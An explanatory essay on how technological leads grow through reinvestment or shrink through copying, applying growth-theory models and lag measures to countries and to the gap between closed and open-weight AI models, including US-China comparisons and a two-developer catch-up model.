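# Will a technological lead last? How leads compound through reinvestment or erode through copying

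## What makes a technological lead grow or shrink

A firm, country or research project has a technological lead when it can do something others cannot yet do, or can do it better or more cheaply. Economists have mostly studied leads between countries, as part of growth theory and the long argument over whether poor countries catch up with rich ones. Writers on artificial intelligence (AI) took up the question because AI may come to do research itself, which could turn a small lead in AI into a large lead in many other fields. A lead tends to grow when the leader uses its better technology to reach the next advance sooner, and to shrink when others copy what the leader has found, usually for less than it cost to find.

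In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, a technical report on how fast a self-improving AI might grow, Yudkowsky (2013) asked why no country is vastly ahead of the runner-up. The question came out of his debate with the economist Robin Hanson over whether one AI project could outrun the rest of the world. If knowledge helps to produce more knowledge, the country that knows most should advance fastest, and its advantage should compound. Yudkowsky's answer is that knowledge spreads beyond the country that produced it. He argued that China's economy was then growing by about 8% a year, compared with about 3% for Australia's, because China could cheaply import knowledge that others had already paid to produce. Both countries have slowed since, but China still grew faster in 2025, at 5.0% compared with Australia's 2.0%, according to International Monetary Fund figures listed by the Australian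 Industry Group (2026), a business association.

For contrast, Yudkowsky described a case with no copying, in which hominids, the line that led to modern humans, moved further and further ahead of chimpanzees. A genetic change that improved a hominid brain stayed in the hominid gene pool, so chimpanzees could not catch up by acquiring it. He argued that if such genes had been spreading between the species, hominids would not have pulled far ahead, even if each improvement in their brains made the next one more likely.

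Species differ in so many ways that this comparison proves little by itself. *Population Growth and Technological Change* (Kremer, 1993) offers a closer test by comparing human populations. Rising seas at the end of the ice age, around 10,000 BC, flooded the land bridges and nearly ended contact between the Old World, the Americas, mainland Australia, Tasmania and the small Flinders Island. Kremer reasoned that larger regions would hold more people, and therefore more inventors, so without contact they should pull ahead. By 1500 the ranking in technology matched the ranking in land area. The Old World came first, then the Americas with their cities and elaborate calendars, then Australia. Tasmania lacked even Australian tools such as the boomerang and the spear-thrower, and the last inhabitants of Flinders Island had died out some 4,000 years after the sea isolated them. Population density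 followed the same order, at about 4.85 people per square kilometre in the Old World, 0.36 in the Americas and 0.026 in Australia.

Kremer put the odds of the four inhabited regions falling into this order by chance at 1 in 24. This evidence is only suggestive, because there are just four cases and the quality of the land also differed. Still, the order is roughly what we would expect if human societies diverge in technology once they stop copying each other.

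### Reinvestment and leakage

The leader is the actor with the most advanced technology in a field, and a follower is any actor behind it. If one firm's battery stores 300 watt-hours per kilogram and another's stores 250, the first firm leads in batteries, though it may be a follower in motors.

Reinvestment can run through output, tools or people. A better technology raises output, and some of the extra output funds more research. A faster computer helps engineers design its successor. In Kremer's account of early history, better farming fed more people, and some of them invented things. In each case, the effect depends on how much each advance contributes to the next. Yudkowsky illustrates this with the first nuclear reactor, built in Chicago in 1942, where each neutron led on average to 1.0006 new ones. That was enough to double the neutron level every two minutes, while any number below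 one would have made the reaction die away. He used the example to show that a feedback process can change character at a threshold, not to claim that AI must behave like uranium.

Leakage exists because any number of people can use the same idea at once. Jones (2019), reviewing in *Paul Romer* the work for which Romer shared the 2018 Nobel prize in economics, distinguishes objects from ideas. Objects are rival, meaning that if one person uses a gallon of petrol or an hour of a doctor's time, nobody else can use it. Ideas are nonrival, so any number of assembly lines can use the same chip design at the same time. One of Romer's favourite examples was oral rehydration therapy, a mixture of water, salts and sugar that saves children from dying of diarrhoea. The recipe does not become scarcer as more parents use it.

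Ideas are nonrival, meaning that one actor's use of an idea doesn't prevent another's, and this can help a lead either grow or shrink. A firm that wants to double its output has to build a second factory and hire a second workforce, but it does not have to invent its product again. A large actor therefore gains more from an idea, because it can apply it to more production. A follower can also use the idea without reinventing it, if it can get hold of it. How easily it can do so depends on what economists call excludability. *Endogenous Technological Change* (Romer, 1989) described technology as "partially excludable". Patents and secrecy keep some users out, but later inventors still learn from earlier inventions.

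Economists call knowledge a spillover when one actor produces it and others use it without paying its full cost. Imitation is the work of copying. Suppose a leader spends $100 million finding out which of ten designs works, and a follower that hears the answer builds that design for $30 million. The spillover is the knowledge of which design works, and it saved the follower $70 million, although imitation still cost $30 million. A follower can also benefit from a spillover without imitating, for example by learning which designs failed and trying an eleventh.

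Followers benefit from new knowledge only if they can use it. Kremer observes that Belgium is rich without having invented much of the technology it uses, because its people have the skills and its institutions are good enough to use what others invented. Followers can also do their own research. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) models two AI developers, with the follower starting six months behind and advancing through both its own research and diffusion from the leader. If the follower overtakes the leader, that diffusion stops.

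### Exponential and superexponential growth

Whether reinvestment widens a gap depends on the kind of growth it produces. Growth is exponential when a quantity rises by the same percentage every year, however small that percentage is. Yudkowsky points out that something growing by 0.25% a year is growing exponentially. *Report on Whether AI Could Drive Explosive Economic Growth* (Davidson, 2021) says that the world economy has grown by about 3% a year since 1900, doubling every 20 to 30 years. Growth of 30% a year would also be exponential, but the economy would double every two to three years.

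If two countries grow exponentially at the same rate, their relative size never changes. Tom Davidson's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (Forethought, 2025) uses the example of the United States and Britain. American output is about eight times British output, and it would still be eight times as large after a century of equal growth rates.

Growth is superexponential when the growth rate rises over time, so each doubling takes less time than the last. Suppose an economy takes 20 years to go from 100 to 200, then 10 years to reach 400, then 5 to reach 800. The table compares growth along this path with steady 3% growth, for a leader that starts at 200 and a follower that starts at 100, with no copying between them.

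| Years elapsed | Leader, steady 3% | Follower, steady 3% | Leader, accelerating | Follower, accelerating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 200 | 100 | 200 | 100 |
| 10 | 269 | 134 | 400 | 133 |
| 15 | 312 | 156 | 800 | 160 |

The follower does about as well on either path, but on the accelerating path the leader goes from twice the follower's size to five times, even though the follower is never more than 20 years behind on the same curve. The leader's calculated size becomes infinite in year 20, so a curve like this can only describe part of any real history.

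Growth has accelerated over long stretches of history. In Kremer's data, the world's population grew by about 0.0004% a year around 300,000 BC, by 0.06% around the year 1 and by 2% in 1960, before slowing. He treats population as a rough gauge of technology because the food supply limited population for most of that time. Davidson (2021), in *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?*, notes that total world output accelerated over the last 10,000 years, but that output per person in the most advanced economies has grown at a steady rate for the last 150.

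This suggests a second answer to Yudkowsky's puzzle. If growth at the frontier is only exponential, the richest country would not run away from the runner-up even with sealed borders, so leakage is less necessary as an explanation than he supposed. It is hard to tell how much weight to give this, because the advanced economies have borrowed from one another throughout those 150 years, and their steady growth is weak evidence of how any of them would have fared alone.

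### Widening, settling or closing

When a leader reinvests and a follower copies, the ratio between them can grow, settle at a constant level or fall until the follower catches up. It settles, for example, if the leader improves by 5% a year and the follower does no research but closes a quarter of the gap each year. If they start at 200 and 100, the leader gains 10 in the first year and the follower gains 25, so the ratio falls from 2 to 1.68. As the gap narrows, the follower has less to copy and its growth slows. The ratio settles at 1.2, where both grow at the same rate. With the leader at 120 and the follower at 100, a quarter of the gap is 5, so the follower also grows by 5%. If the two had started closer together than this, the ratio would have risen to 1.2.

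Copying alone never closes a gap while the leader keeps moving. The follower must also do research of its own, or the leader must slow down. Both seem to have happened among countries. *Converging to Convergence* (Kremer, Willis and You, 2021) found that poor countries have been catching up with rich ones since 2000, after decades in which they mostly did not, and traced this both to faster growth among the poor and to slower growth at the frontier. *Convergence from Above* (Imam, 2026), an International Monetary Fund working paper, attributes close to a third of the measured convergence between 1960 and 2019 to compression near the top, where some rich economies slipped towards weaker long-run paths. A shrinking gap is therefore poor evidence of fast copying unless one also checks whether the leader slowed down. China's growth doesn't cleanly measure copying either, because in the standard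 theory a poor country also catches up by accumulating capital. Catching up can also stall, as it has since 2019 in many developing economies, especially outside China and India, according to the World Bank's *Global Economic Prospects* (2026).

A gap widens when copying is weak or when the leader's growth outpaces it. Pritchett (1997), in *Divergence, Big Time*, estimated that the ratio of income per head between the richest and the poorest country rose from 8.7 in 1870 to 45.2 in 1990. The 1870 figure is partly an assumption, since most poor countries kept no accounts then and Pritchett had to work out the lowest income on which a population could have survived. But it is hard to dispute that the gap widened. For example, income per head in Mali was about a fifth of Britain's in 1800 and is about a twenty-fifth today, according to Coefficient Giving's *The staggering welfare consequences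 of catch-up growth*.

Over much the same period, 17 of today's rich countries drew closer together in income. Australia, the richest of them in 1870, had the slowest growth up to 1960. Pritchett warns that this is close to a tautology, because a list of countries that are rich now leaves out those that fell behind. Even so, the contrast limits Yudkowsky's answer, which works for the leader and its nearest rivals, who could use each other's knowledge. In much of the world, the same knowledge was available in principle but made far less difference. The World Bank's chief economist has warned that AI could widen the gap again. Axios' *Poorest countries aren't set up to benefit from AI productivity* (2026) reports, from the bank's figures, that developing economies have less than a quarter of data-centre capacity and the 24 poorest have less than a tenth of 1%.

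A gap can also widen even if copying doesn't slow down. If the leader in the example above improved by 50% a year instead of 5%, and the follower still closed a quarter of the distance each year, the ratio between them would settle at 3 instead of 1.2. If the leader's growth rate kept rising, the ratio would never settle. Yudkowsky gives an extreme example that he himself finds implausible, where a simple trick yields superintelligence (an AI far more capable than any human) five seconds after its discovery. The runner-up would be very unlikely to find the same trick in that time, so almost nothing else about the two projects would matter.

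### Staying first, pulling away and outgrowing everyone

People who argue about whether a lead will last often mean different things by "last". *Agreements Have a Clock* defines keeping the lead as remaining ahead of the follower, by any margin, until the leader reaches a set level of capability. A leader that settles 20% ahead of its imitator stays first indefinitely, even though its lead never grows further.

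A leader can widen its margin for a long time and still lose first place. According to the figure Forethought uses, Britain's share of world output rose about eightfold during the Industrial Revolution. Britain was still about a third richer per person than the United States in 1870, by Pritchett's numbers, but by 1960 the United States was the richest country in the world.

Evidence that a leader will stay first for a decade is almost no evidence that it will outgrow the world, which means producing more than all other actors combined. The United States accounts for about a quarter of world output. If it grew by 4% a year and everyone else grew by 3%, its share would rise every year, but it would still need about 114 years to match the others' combined output. Superexponential growth would not necessarily help. Forethought points out that if the other countries traded freely among themselves,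 they would act as one economy with three quarters of world output, and that larger economy would accelerate faster. On that reasoning, a country or bloc of allies needs more than half of world output before acceleration helps it outgrow the rest.

A judgement about a particular lead needs these estimates, roughly in this order:

1. how far ahead the leader is now, both in time and as a ratio;
2. which growth equations fit the leader and the follower;
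3. how strongly being ahead raises the leader's own rate of progress;
4. which of them will invest more, given what each stands to gain;
5. how fast knowledge reaches the follower through ordinary channels, and which parts of it resist copying;
6. how much time theft would save the follower;
7. what the leader would give up by isolating itself to stop the leaks;
8. how long the lead has to last before the leader could make it permanent.

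## Measuring how large a lead is

Suppose the leading robot maker builds 800 robots a day and each of its rivals builds 400, a rate the leader passed six months ago. There are at least five ways to measure this lead.

| Measure | Question it answers | In this example |
|---|---|---|
| Calendar lag | How long ago was the leader where the follower is now? | 6 months |
| Capability gap | How much more can the leader do today? | 400 robots a day |
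| Level ratio (R) | How many times the follower's level is the leader's? | 2 |
| Catch-up time | How long would the follower need if the leader stopped? | 9 months, if the follower doubles its output every nine months |
| Share of the total | How much of everyone's output comes from the leader? | Two thirds with one rival, a fifth with eight |

The right measure depends on the decision. A leader asking whether it can pause without losing its lead should look at catch-up time, which is how long the follower would need to reach the leader's current level. Calendar lag is a poor substitute because it measures how long the leader took to advance from the follower's current level, and the follower might be slower if it has less money or faster if it can copy. Someone asking whether the leader could outgrow the world needs to know its share of the world total, which can be small even when the leader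 is well ahead of each rival.

Calendar lag is a useful measure for people who are waiting for a capability to spread. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published in July 2026 by the British government's AI Security Institute, treats the lag between the best closed AI models and the best open-weight ones as preparation time for the people who defend computer networks. It does so because users can reach a closed model only through its developer, who can monitor them and cut them off, while anyone can download an open-weight model, remove its safeguards and run it in private.

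### Converting a lag into a ratio

If a technology doubles every so many months, the number of doublings in the lag gives the ratio between leader and follower:

R = 2^(lag / doubling time)

With a four-month lag, R is 1.26 if the technology doubles every year, 2 if it doubles every four months and 16 if it doubles every month. So if progress speeds up, a follower can stay exactly four months behind while the leader goes from about a quarter better to sixteen times as good. Conversely, if the leader stays twice as good as its follower while the doubling time falls from a year to a month, the lag also falls from a year to a month, and the follower would seem to be closing in even though R is still 2.

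Hacking by AI models is a real example. The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months* reports figures from Lyptus Research, which measured the hacking tasks that models can complete by how long they would take a human. That length has doubled every 5.7 months since 2024, and open models trail closed ones by about 5.7 months, so R is 2. Over the whole period since 2019, the doubling time was 9.8 months. At that slower pace, the same lag would give an R of only 1.5.

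A model's measured level also depends on how much computing the testers allow it. Lyptus found that GPT-5.3 Codex went from 3.1-hour tasks to 10.5-hour tasks when it could use ten million tokens (chunks of text) instead of two million. This 3.4-fold increase is larger than the ratio between closed and open models. A comparison therefore means little unless both models get the same token budget. Even then, a follower short of computing power may be further behind in practice than the comparison suggests.

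### Scores with a ceiling

The formula works for quantities that can keep doubling, such as robots per day or the length of a task. Most AI benchmarks are fixed sets of test tasks that report the percentage a model solves, so no model can score above 100%. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (Fogelson, Brown and colleagues, 2026) shows that the choice between these two kinds of measure can by itself determine whether a gap eventually closes.

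"Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth" compares a frontier developer, whose spending on computing grows exponentially, with a developer on a fixed budget. Both benefit from the same improvements in hardware and algorithms, so the "effective compute" of both grows, but the frontier developer's grows faster. If both start with C₀, then after t years the frontier developer has bᵗC₀ and the other has aᵗC₀, with b > a > 1. A performance measure P is "meek" if the difference P(bᵗC₀) − P(aᵗC₀) shrinks to zero over time, and "mighty" if it doesn't. Every measure with a ceiling is meek, because more compute never lowers the score and so both developers' scores approach the same limit.

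If P has no ceiling, the gap closes only if P grows more slowly than log log C, which itself grows extremely slowly. Here C is effective compute, and the proof also requires P to grow fairly smoothly. For example, if the frontier developer's effective compute grows ninefold a year and the other's threefold, both starting from 1, then after ten years the first has tripled 20 times and the second 10 times. If P rises by one point per tripling, as log C does, the gap is 10 points after ten years and keeps widening. If P rises by one point each time the number of triplings doubles, as log log C does, the gap is one point after ten years and still one point after a hundred.

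Fogelson and colleagues illustrate the choice with two software engineers who use AI to write code. One checks the code at regular intervals and wants each stretch to be correct. The other wants to give the model the longest task it can finish with a tolerable failure rate. Suppose every step of a task succeeds or fails independently, and the leader's model makes a tenth as many errors per step as the follower's.

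| Errors per step (follower, leader) | Success on a ten-step task | Longest task with even odds of success |
|---|---|---|
| 1%, 0.1% | 90.4%, 99.0% | 69 steps, 693 steps |
| 0.1%, 0.01% | 99.0%, 99.9% | 693 steps, 6,931 steps |

The ratio between the models' error rates is ten in both rows. But as both models improve, the gap for the first engineer falls from almost nine percentage points to less than one, so that engineer soon has little reason to pay for the better model. For the second engineer, the gap grows from 624 steps to 6,238.

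Both engineers are measuring something real, so which measure to use depends on what the capability is for. A smartphone can now beat the world chess champion, so the best chess engine's lead is worthless to someone who only wants to beat humans, but it still decides a match between engines. The theorem is also about the long run. Fogelson and colleagues point out that even under a ceiling, a gap first grows and then shrinks, and that it may take a long time to start shrinking. The theorem therefore doesn't show that a gap of a few months is about to close.

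Calendar lag avoids part of this problem because it depends only on the models' ranking and the dates, so two scales that rank the models in the same order give the same lag. But it stops working once both models are at the ceiling, and it doesn't show how much the difference is worth.

The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) handles score ceilings by estimating each model's odds of solving a task, meaning the chance of success divided by the chance of failure. On the scale used in CAISI's (2026) evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro, a Chinese open-weight model, a 200-point increase triples the odds. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260 and DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800, so GPT-5.5 had more than twelve times the odds of solving a given task. On three mathematics competitions in the same evaluation, both models scored 96% or more and looked almost the same.

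### The lag between open-weight and closed models

Epoch AI, a research group, combines many benchmarks into one index and measures the lag of open-weight models as the time since the best closed model first reached the best open-weight model's current score. In October 2025, it reported an average lag of 3.5 months since January 2023 (90% confidence interval 1.1 to 5.3 months). For January to May 2026, it found a lag of four months. This is weak evidence that the lag grew, because four months is well within the earlier interval and the earlier average covers large swings. The open-weight model DeepSeek-V2 matched GPT-4 about 14 months later, while Meta's open-weight Llama 3.1 405B was level with the best closed model for a time in 2024.

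Both averages use a lenient test for catching up. Epoch counts an open-weight model as having caught up when the older closed model no longer scores significantly higher, given the noise in the scores. If Epoch required the open-weight model to score strictly higher, the 2026 lag would be six months instead of four.

The measured lag also depends on the date chosen, and it is shortest on the day the follower releases its model. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, used an index from the testing firm Artificial Analysis. On 3 December 2026 the best open-weight model was Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot, with a score of 337. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached that score 93 days earlier, and the leader, Claude Fable 5.2, was at 368. The lag was only 64 days when Moonshot published the weights on 4 November, and it then grew by a day every day. Willison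 (2026) noted in *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* that Moonshot had been selling access to the model since 23 October, when the same comparison would have given 52 days.

Extending a trend in these lags is also risky. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) found that the lag on another Artificial Analysis index fell from 9.8 months in December 2024 to 2.2 months in April 2026, then rose to 3.4 months in June. In *Prediction*, Dborin used the same index to predict that an open-weight model would reach the frontier on 3 December 2026. Raschka found a lag of 93 days on that date.

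In cybersecurity the lag seems to be longer. AISI found a lag of 6 to 10 months for open-weight models released between January and September 2025. For GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Zhipu released in June 2026, it found a lag of about four months on short hacking tasks and almost seven on a simulated attack through a company's network that would take a human expert about 20 hours. AISI treats the network result as weaker evidence because it has fewer tests of that kind. *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (Barry, October 2026) gives Epoch AI's estimate for Zhipu's next model, GLM-5.3. The longer lag may not be specific to hacking. Epoch's *Open-weight models*, a list of its studies, also includes a lag of about seven months on reasoning about photos of IKEA furniture assembly.

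### One model with five different lags

DeepSeek V4 Pro came out in April 2026, and several groups have measured how far behind it was.

| Tests | Lag |
|---|---|
| Benchmarks that DeepSeek chose for its own report, as read by CAISI | about 2 months |
| Artificial Analysis index, from yaroslavvb | 2.2 months |
| AISI's short hacking tasks | 5 months |
| AISI's simulated network attack | more than 7 months |
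| CAISI's tests in five fields, some of them unpublished | about 8 months |

Training towards public benchmarks probably explains part of this spread. A developer can train a model on tasks that resemble a public test, which is much harder with a test it has never seen. On PortBench, an unpublished CAISI test in which models rewrite software in another programming language, GPT-5.5 scored 78% and DeepSeek V4 Pro 44%. On a mostly private set of abstract puzzles, the scores were 79% and 46%. Epoch notes that open-weight models tend to do worse on private benchmarks than closed models do, so its estimates of three and four months are probably too low.

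CAISI is an American agency evaluating a Chinese rival, so its result deserves some suspicion. But it committed to its benchmarks in advance, ran the model with DeepSeek's recommended settings, and reproduced DeepSeek's reported score on a public science test. The two sides therefore seem to disagree less about how the model scored than about which tests matter. Some of the difference may also reflect a real weakness on long, practical tasks that DeepSeek's choice of tests did not reveal.

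Old tests can also make a follower look closer to the leader than it is. SemiAnalysis' *Are open models catching up* gave the earlier DeepSeek V3 a score of 94.1, against 95.5 for GPT-4o, which OpenAI had released seven months before V3. Using today's harder tests, yaroslavvb found that V3 was only as good as Claude 3 Opus, which was 9.8 months older.

### Models that the leader keeps to itself

Almost all of these comparisons start from the leader's released models. Epoch and Raschka both warn that the leading companies may have had stronger ones in private. Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026 but gave access only to selected defenders, because the model could build complete cyberattack tools by itself. Five months later, *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026), a study from Anthropic, reported that GLM-5.3 also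 had strong abilities of this kind and that anyone could download it. A comparison limited to generally available models would have missed the start of that lead.

A hidden model can change the ratio R a lot, because doubling a lag squares R. Suppose the measured lag is three months, but the leader has privately had a better model for another three, making the true lag six months. If the technology doubles every four months, R is 2.8 instead of 1.7. Followers may also hold models back, which would cancel some of the error.

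### The gap between the United States and China

Published estimates of this gap range from weeks to most of a year. On 20 July 2026, *Why China's open-weight AI model Kimi K3 is sparking anxiety* (Shen, 2026) reported that analysts thought Moonshot's new model, Kimi K3, could narrow the gap to weeks. Three days later, *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found the model far below the best American ones at hacking. It reached step 17 of a 32-step network attack on average, while the best American models reached step 28.5. In a test with 41 software flaws, it never ran code of its own choosing on the target, while the best models did so for about 20 of the flaws.

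*In A.I. Race, U.S. Models Have the Edge* (Volz and Metz, 2026) reported in September that Western experts generally put the United States around six months ahead. In October, China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) put the performance difference at about 3%, the lowest on record. Both figures could be true, since a small difference in scores can correspond to a long lag. *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (Ahmed, 2026) reported in late November that Chinese models may fall behind by up to nine months. CAISI's trend lines gave a lag of roughly eight months in May. Raschka's estimate of three months for Kimi K3.1 Pro is more recent but relies on a single index. Six to eight months looks like the best estimate for broad capability, although nobody outside the companies can correct it for private models.

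The open-weight lag is different from China's lag, though many people treat them as the same because the strongest open-weight models are Chinese. Raschka put Amazon's Ergo, an American open-weight model, 177 days behind the closed frontier, so this kind of lag can exist within one country. Chinese companies also keep some models closed. This made little difference in spring 2026, when Epoch's index had Alibaba's closed Qwen 3.6 Plus at 149 and the open-weight Kimi K2.6 at 152. But if Chinese developers stopped releasing the weights of their best models, the open-weight lag would grow even if China's progress had not slowed.

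A short lag also doesn't show that the follower could have reached the same level alone, since some developers train their models on the outputs of stronger ones (a practice called distillation). Nor does the lag account for computer chips, where Volz and Metz call the American advantage undeniable. If both countries had equally good models, the one with more chips could still run more copies.

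## Choosing equations for the leader and the follower

A measured lag or ratio describes a lead on one date. To estimate the lead in five years, we need one equation for the leader's progress and another for the follower's. For the leader, we can start with growth at a constant rate g. The follower's equation is harder to choose because it depends on how copying varies with the size of the gap. Economists have proposed several equations, which give similar predictions when the follower is close behind but very different ones when it is far behind.

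### Copying a fixed share of the gap

The usual starting point is *Investment in Humans, Technological Diffusion, and Economic Growth* (Nelson and Phelps, 1966). Nelson and Phelps noted that better-educated American farmers adopted new techniques sooner because they could judge which ones were promising, while less-educated farmers sensibly waited until someone they knew had succeeded. In their model, followers therefore close a fixed share of the remaining gap each year, and education raises that share.

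If the leader's level is L and the follower's is F, copying adds δ(L − F) to F each year. Dividing by F gives the follower's growth rate, δ(R − 1), where R is the ratio L/F. The ratio stops changing when the follower grows as fast as the leader, so that δ(R − 1) = g, which gives

R = 1 + g/δ

The leader was at the follower's current level ln(R)/g years ago. Here ln is the natural logarithm, and growth compounds continuously.

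Suppose δ is 4% a year. If the leader grows by 2% a year, R settles at 1.5 and the lag is about 20 years. If the leader speeds up to 20% a year, R eventually rises to 6, but the lag falls to about 9 years. A faster leader opens a larger gap, which leaves the follower more to copy each year. R would pass 2.4 within three years of the leader speeding up.

Nelson and Phelps first tried an even simpler model, in which the follower always stays the same number of years behind. With a 20-year lag, the same acceleration would raise R from 1.5 to about 58. They were not satisfied with this model because people have more reason to adopt new techniques quickly when those techniques are more profitable.

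If the follower's own research would make it grow at a rate g_F without copying, the ratio settles at R = 1 + (g − g_F)/δ. In the example with 2% growth, the ratio would settle at 1.25 instead of 1.5 if the follower's own research added 1% a year. If it added 2%, matching the leader's growth, the gap would close.

### When distance makes copying harder

Under this rule, copying adds more to a follower's growth rate the further behind it is, without limit. That seems wrong for very large gaps. With δ at 4%, a country at a hundredth of the leader's level would almost quintuple its level in a year. Benhabib and Spiegel (2005), in *Human Capital and Technology Diffusion*, compared the rule with a logistic one, in which copying adds δ(1 − 1/R) to the follower's growth rate. This never exceeds δ, however large R becomes.

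| Ratio R | Growth from Nelson-Phelps copying, δ = 4% | Growth from logistic copying, δ = 4% |
|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | 0.40% a year | 0.36% a year |
| 2 | 4% a year | 2% a year |
| 10 | 36% a year | 3.6% a year |
| 100 | 396% a year | 3.96% a year |

With logistic copying, the ratio settles where δ(1 − 1/R) = g − g_F, or

R = δ / (δ − (g − g_F))

R settles at a constant value only if g − g_F is less than δ. If the gap is larger, the follower keeps falling further behind, even if it started close. For example, suppose the follower does no research and has a δ of 4%. If the leader grows by 2% a year, R settles at 2. If the leader then speeds up to 20% a year, R reaches about 11 after ten years and 55 after twenty, and keeps rising.

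With logistic copying, the ratio R is extremely sensitive to the leader's growth advantage, g − g_F, when that advantage is close to δ. An advantage of 3.9 percentage points gives an R of 40, but at 4.1 points R grows without limit. Nelson-Phelps copying gives an R of about 2 in both cases. So if the logistic form is right, precise forecasts of R are unreliable when g − g_F is near δ.

One way to choose between the forms is to ask how much copying costs a follower that is very far behind. Benhabib and Spiegel, in a 2002 draft of the same work, showed that if this cost falls towards zero as the follower's distance from the leader grows, every follower eventually grows as fast as the leader. If the cost has a floor, the result is logistic. A floor seems more realistic for something like a chip factory, because a country without engineers cannot copy a design cheaply, however many designs are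 available. For a phone app, the cost may come closer to falling towards zero.

In the logistic form, followers also gain the most ground in absolute terms when they are at half the leader's level. *Avoiding the Trap*, a Kiel Institute working paper, calls the idea that diffusion is strongest at a medium gap an artificial construction meant to explain what economists had observed. This criticism of the exact formula is fair, because a cost floor explains why there would be some limit on copying but not why followers' gains would peak at exactly half the leader's level.

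In the 2002 draft, Benhabib and Spiegel tested the forms on 84 countries between 1960 and 1995. They measured total factor productivity, the part of output that the amounts of capital and labour do not explain. Their equation has an exponent s that equals −1 for Nelson-Phelps copying and 1 for logistic copying, and they estimated s from the data. The estimates ran from 0.8 to 3.2, depending on which other factors they included. Each was more than two standard errors above −1, which is good evidence against Nelson-Phelps copying across this wide range of countries. But none was two standard errors above 0, so the evidence for the logistic form is weaker.

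At s = 0, the follower closes a fixed share of the gap between the logarithms of the two levels. Under this log-gap copying, R always settles at e^((g − g_F)/δ). With δ at 4%, as before, and no research by the follower, R settles at 1.65 when the leader grows by 2% and at 148 when the leader grows by 20%. Although R is stable in both cases, a follower at 1/148 of the leader's level has been left behind for most practical purposes.

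Benhabib and Spiegel also estimated that a country needed an average of 1.78 years of schooling among its adults in 1960 to keep up with the United States in productivity growth. Of the 27 countries below that threshold, 22 grew more slowly than the United States over the next 35 years, while 49 of all 84 countries grew faster than it. The threshold was estimated from these same growth figures, so the match is weaker evidence than it looks. The estimate also ranged from 1.3 to 2.8 years in other versions of the equation. By 1995 only Mali, Mozambique, Nepal and Niger were below the updated threshold of 1.95 years.

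### Adding self-reinforcement

So far the leader's growth rate has not depended on its level. To add that dependence, we can assume that each actor's own research makes it grow at a rate of c·A^β, where A is its level and c sets the overall pace. If β is zero, growth is exponential. If β is 0.5, an actor's growth rate doubles each time its level quadruples. If both actors have the same c and β, the leader's growth rate from its own research is R^β times the follower's.

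Consider a leader that is 1% ahead, with β at 0.5 and the follower's own growth at 10%. The leader's higher level raises its growth rate by about 0.5%, from 10% to 10.05%, so it gains 0.05 percentage points a year. If δ is 10%, copying gives the follower 10% of the 1% gap, or 0.1 points. The gap therefore closes. In general, a small gap of size x gives the leader an advantage of about β·g·x and gives the follower about δ·x from copying. A small gap widens only if

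β·g > δ

This holds for Nelson-Phelps, log-gap and logistic copying because they are almost the same when R is close to 1, though they differ for larger gaps. The table keeps β at 0.5, and both δ and the follower's own growth rate at 10%.

| Ratio R | Leader's growth | Follower's growth, Nelson-Phelps copying | Follower's growth, logistic copying |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 14.1% | 20% | 15% |
| 2.62 | 16.2% | 26.2% | 16.2% |
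| 4 | 20% | 40% | 17.5% |
| 9 | 30% | 90% | 18.9% |

With Nelson-Phelps copying, the follower grows faster than the leader at every ratio R of leader to follower, so any lead is shrinking. With logistic copying, a lead shrinks if R is below about 2.6 and widens if R is larger. At the turning point, the leader's advantage, √R − 1, equals the follower's gain from copying, 1 − 1/R (both in units of 10% a year), which gives R = 2.618.

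These numbers are hypothetical, and they hold only at one moment, because both actors' growth rates rise as they advance. With logistic copying, the turning point falls to about 1.5 once the follower's own growth reaches 15%, and at 20% every lead widens. A 2-to-1 lead that starts in the table's second column of followers therefore narrows for only about two and a half years, to 1.98, before growing. With Nelson-Phelps copying, the same lead narrows for about seven years, to 1.6, before growing.

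A very small lead takes longer to recover. If both actors start with growth of about 10%, a 1% lead shrinks to 0.74% over ten years. By then their growth has reached the 20% threshold, where β·g equals δ, and the lead starts to recover. It returns to 1% only around year 16, when both are growing by 50% a year. So crossing the threshold gives the leader little unless growth stays above δ/β for long enough before it reaches a limit, such as a shortage of energy or materials.

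### A model of two AI developers

The two-developer model in *Agreements Have a Clock*, by the economist Li Gan, combines copying with self-reinforcement. It measures capability on an index that starts at 0, where AI can automate machine-learning engineering, and ends at 1, where AI surpasses human scientists in every field. The follower's progress each month is

own research + δ × (leader's capability − follower's capability)

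The own-research term starts from a base speed and rises for two reasons. Computing power doubles every six months in the model, so it quadruples each year, but quadrupling the computing power used for research only doubles the pace, so research capacity doubles each year. Research also becomes ten times as productive between 0 and 1, because better models help build their successors. The other term is Nelson-Phelps copying, with δ at 10.6% a month.

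The follower starts six months behind the leader, a gap of 0.058 on the index. Copying raises its index by 0.0062 a month and its own research adds 0.0014, so copying accounts for 81% of its progress. If the leader then stopped advancing, the follower would need 12 months to catch up, twice its six-month lag.

Catching up takes longer than the lag because copying fades as the gap closes. Suppose a follower is 40 points behind, gains 1 point a month from research and copies 10% of the gap each month. At first it gains 5 points a month. If the leader was also moving at 5 points a month, the lag is 8 months. Now the leader halts. The follower closes the first 20 points in about 5 months, but by then copying adds only 2 points a month, and the last 20 points take another 11 months. *Agreements Have a Clock* gives the general formula for constant research speeds:

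catch-up time = ln(1 + u)/δ

Here u is the follower's progress from copying divided by its progress from research at the moment of the halt. In the example u is 4, and the catch-up time is 16 months. If u is close to zero, the catch-up time is close to the lag.

This makes the follower's own research very important as it closes the last of the gap. Halving δ in the full model adds less than three months to the catch-up time. If the follower had the leader's computing power, it would catch a halted leader in 4.4 months without copying anything. That is less than its six-month lag because it would have more computing power now than the leader had when it made the same progress. For the same reason, catch-up time can shrink while the gap stays the same. If both developers pause and their computing power keeps growing, after two years a follower that secretly restarts needs 5.7 months to catch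 up, down from 12.

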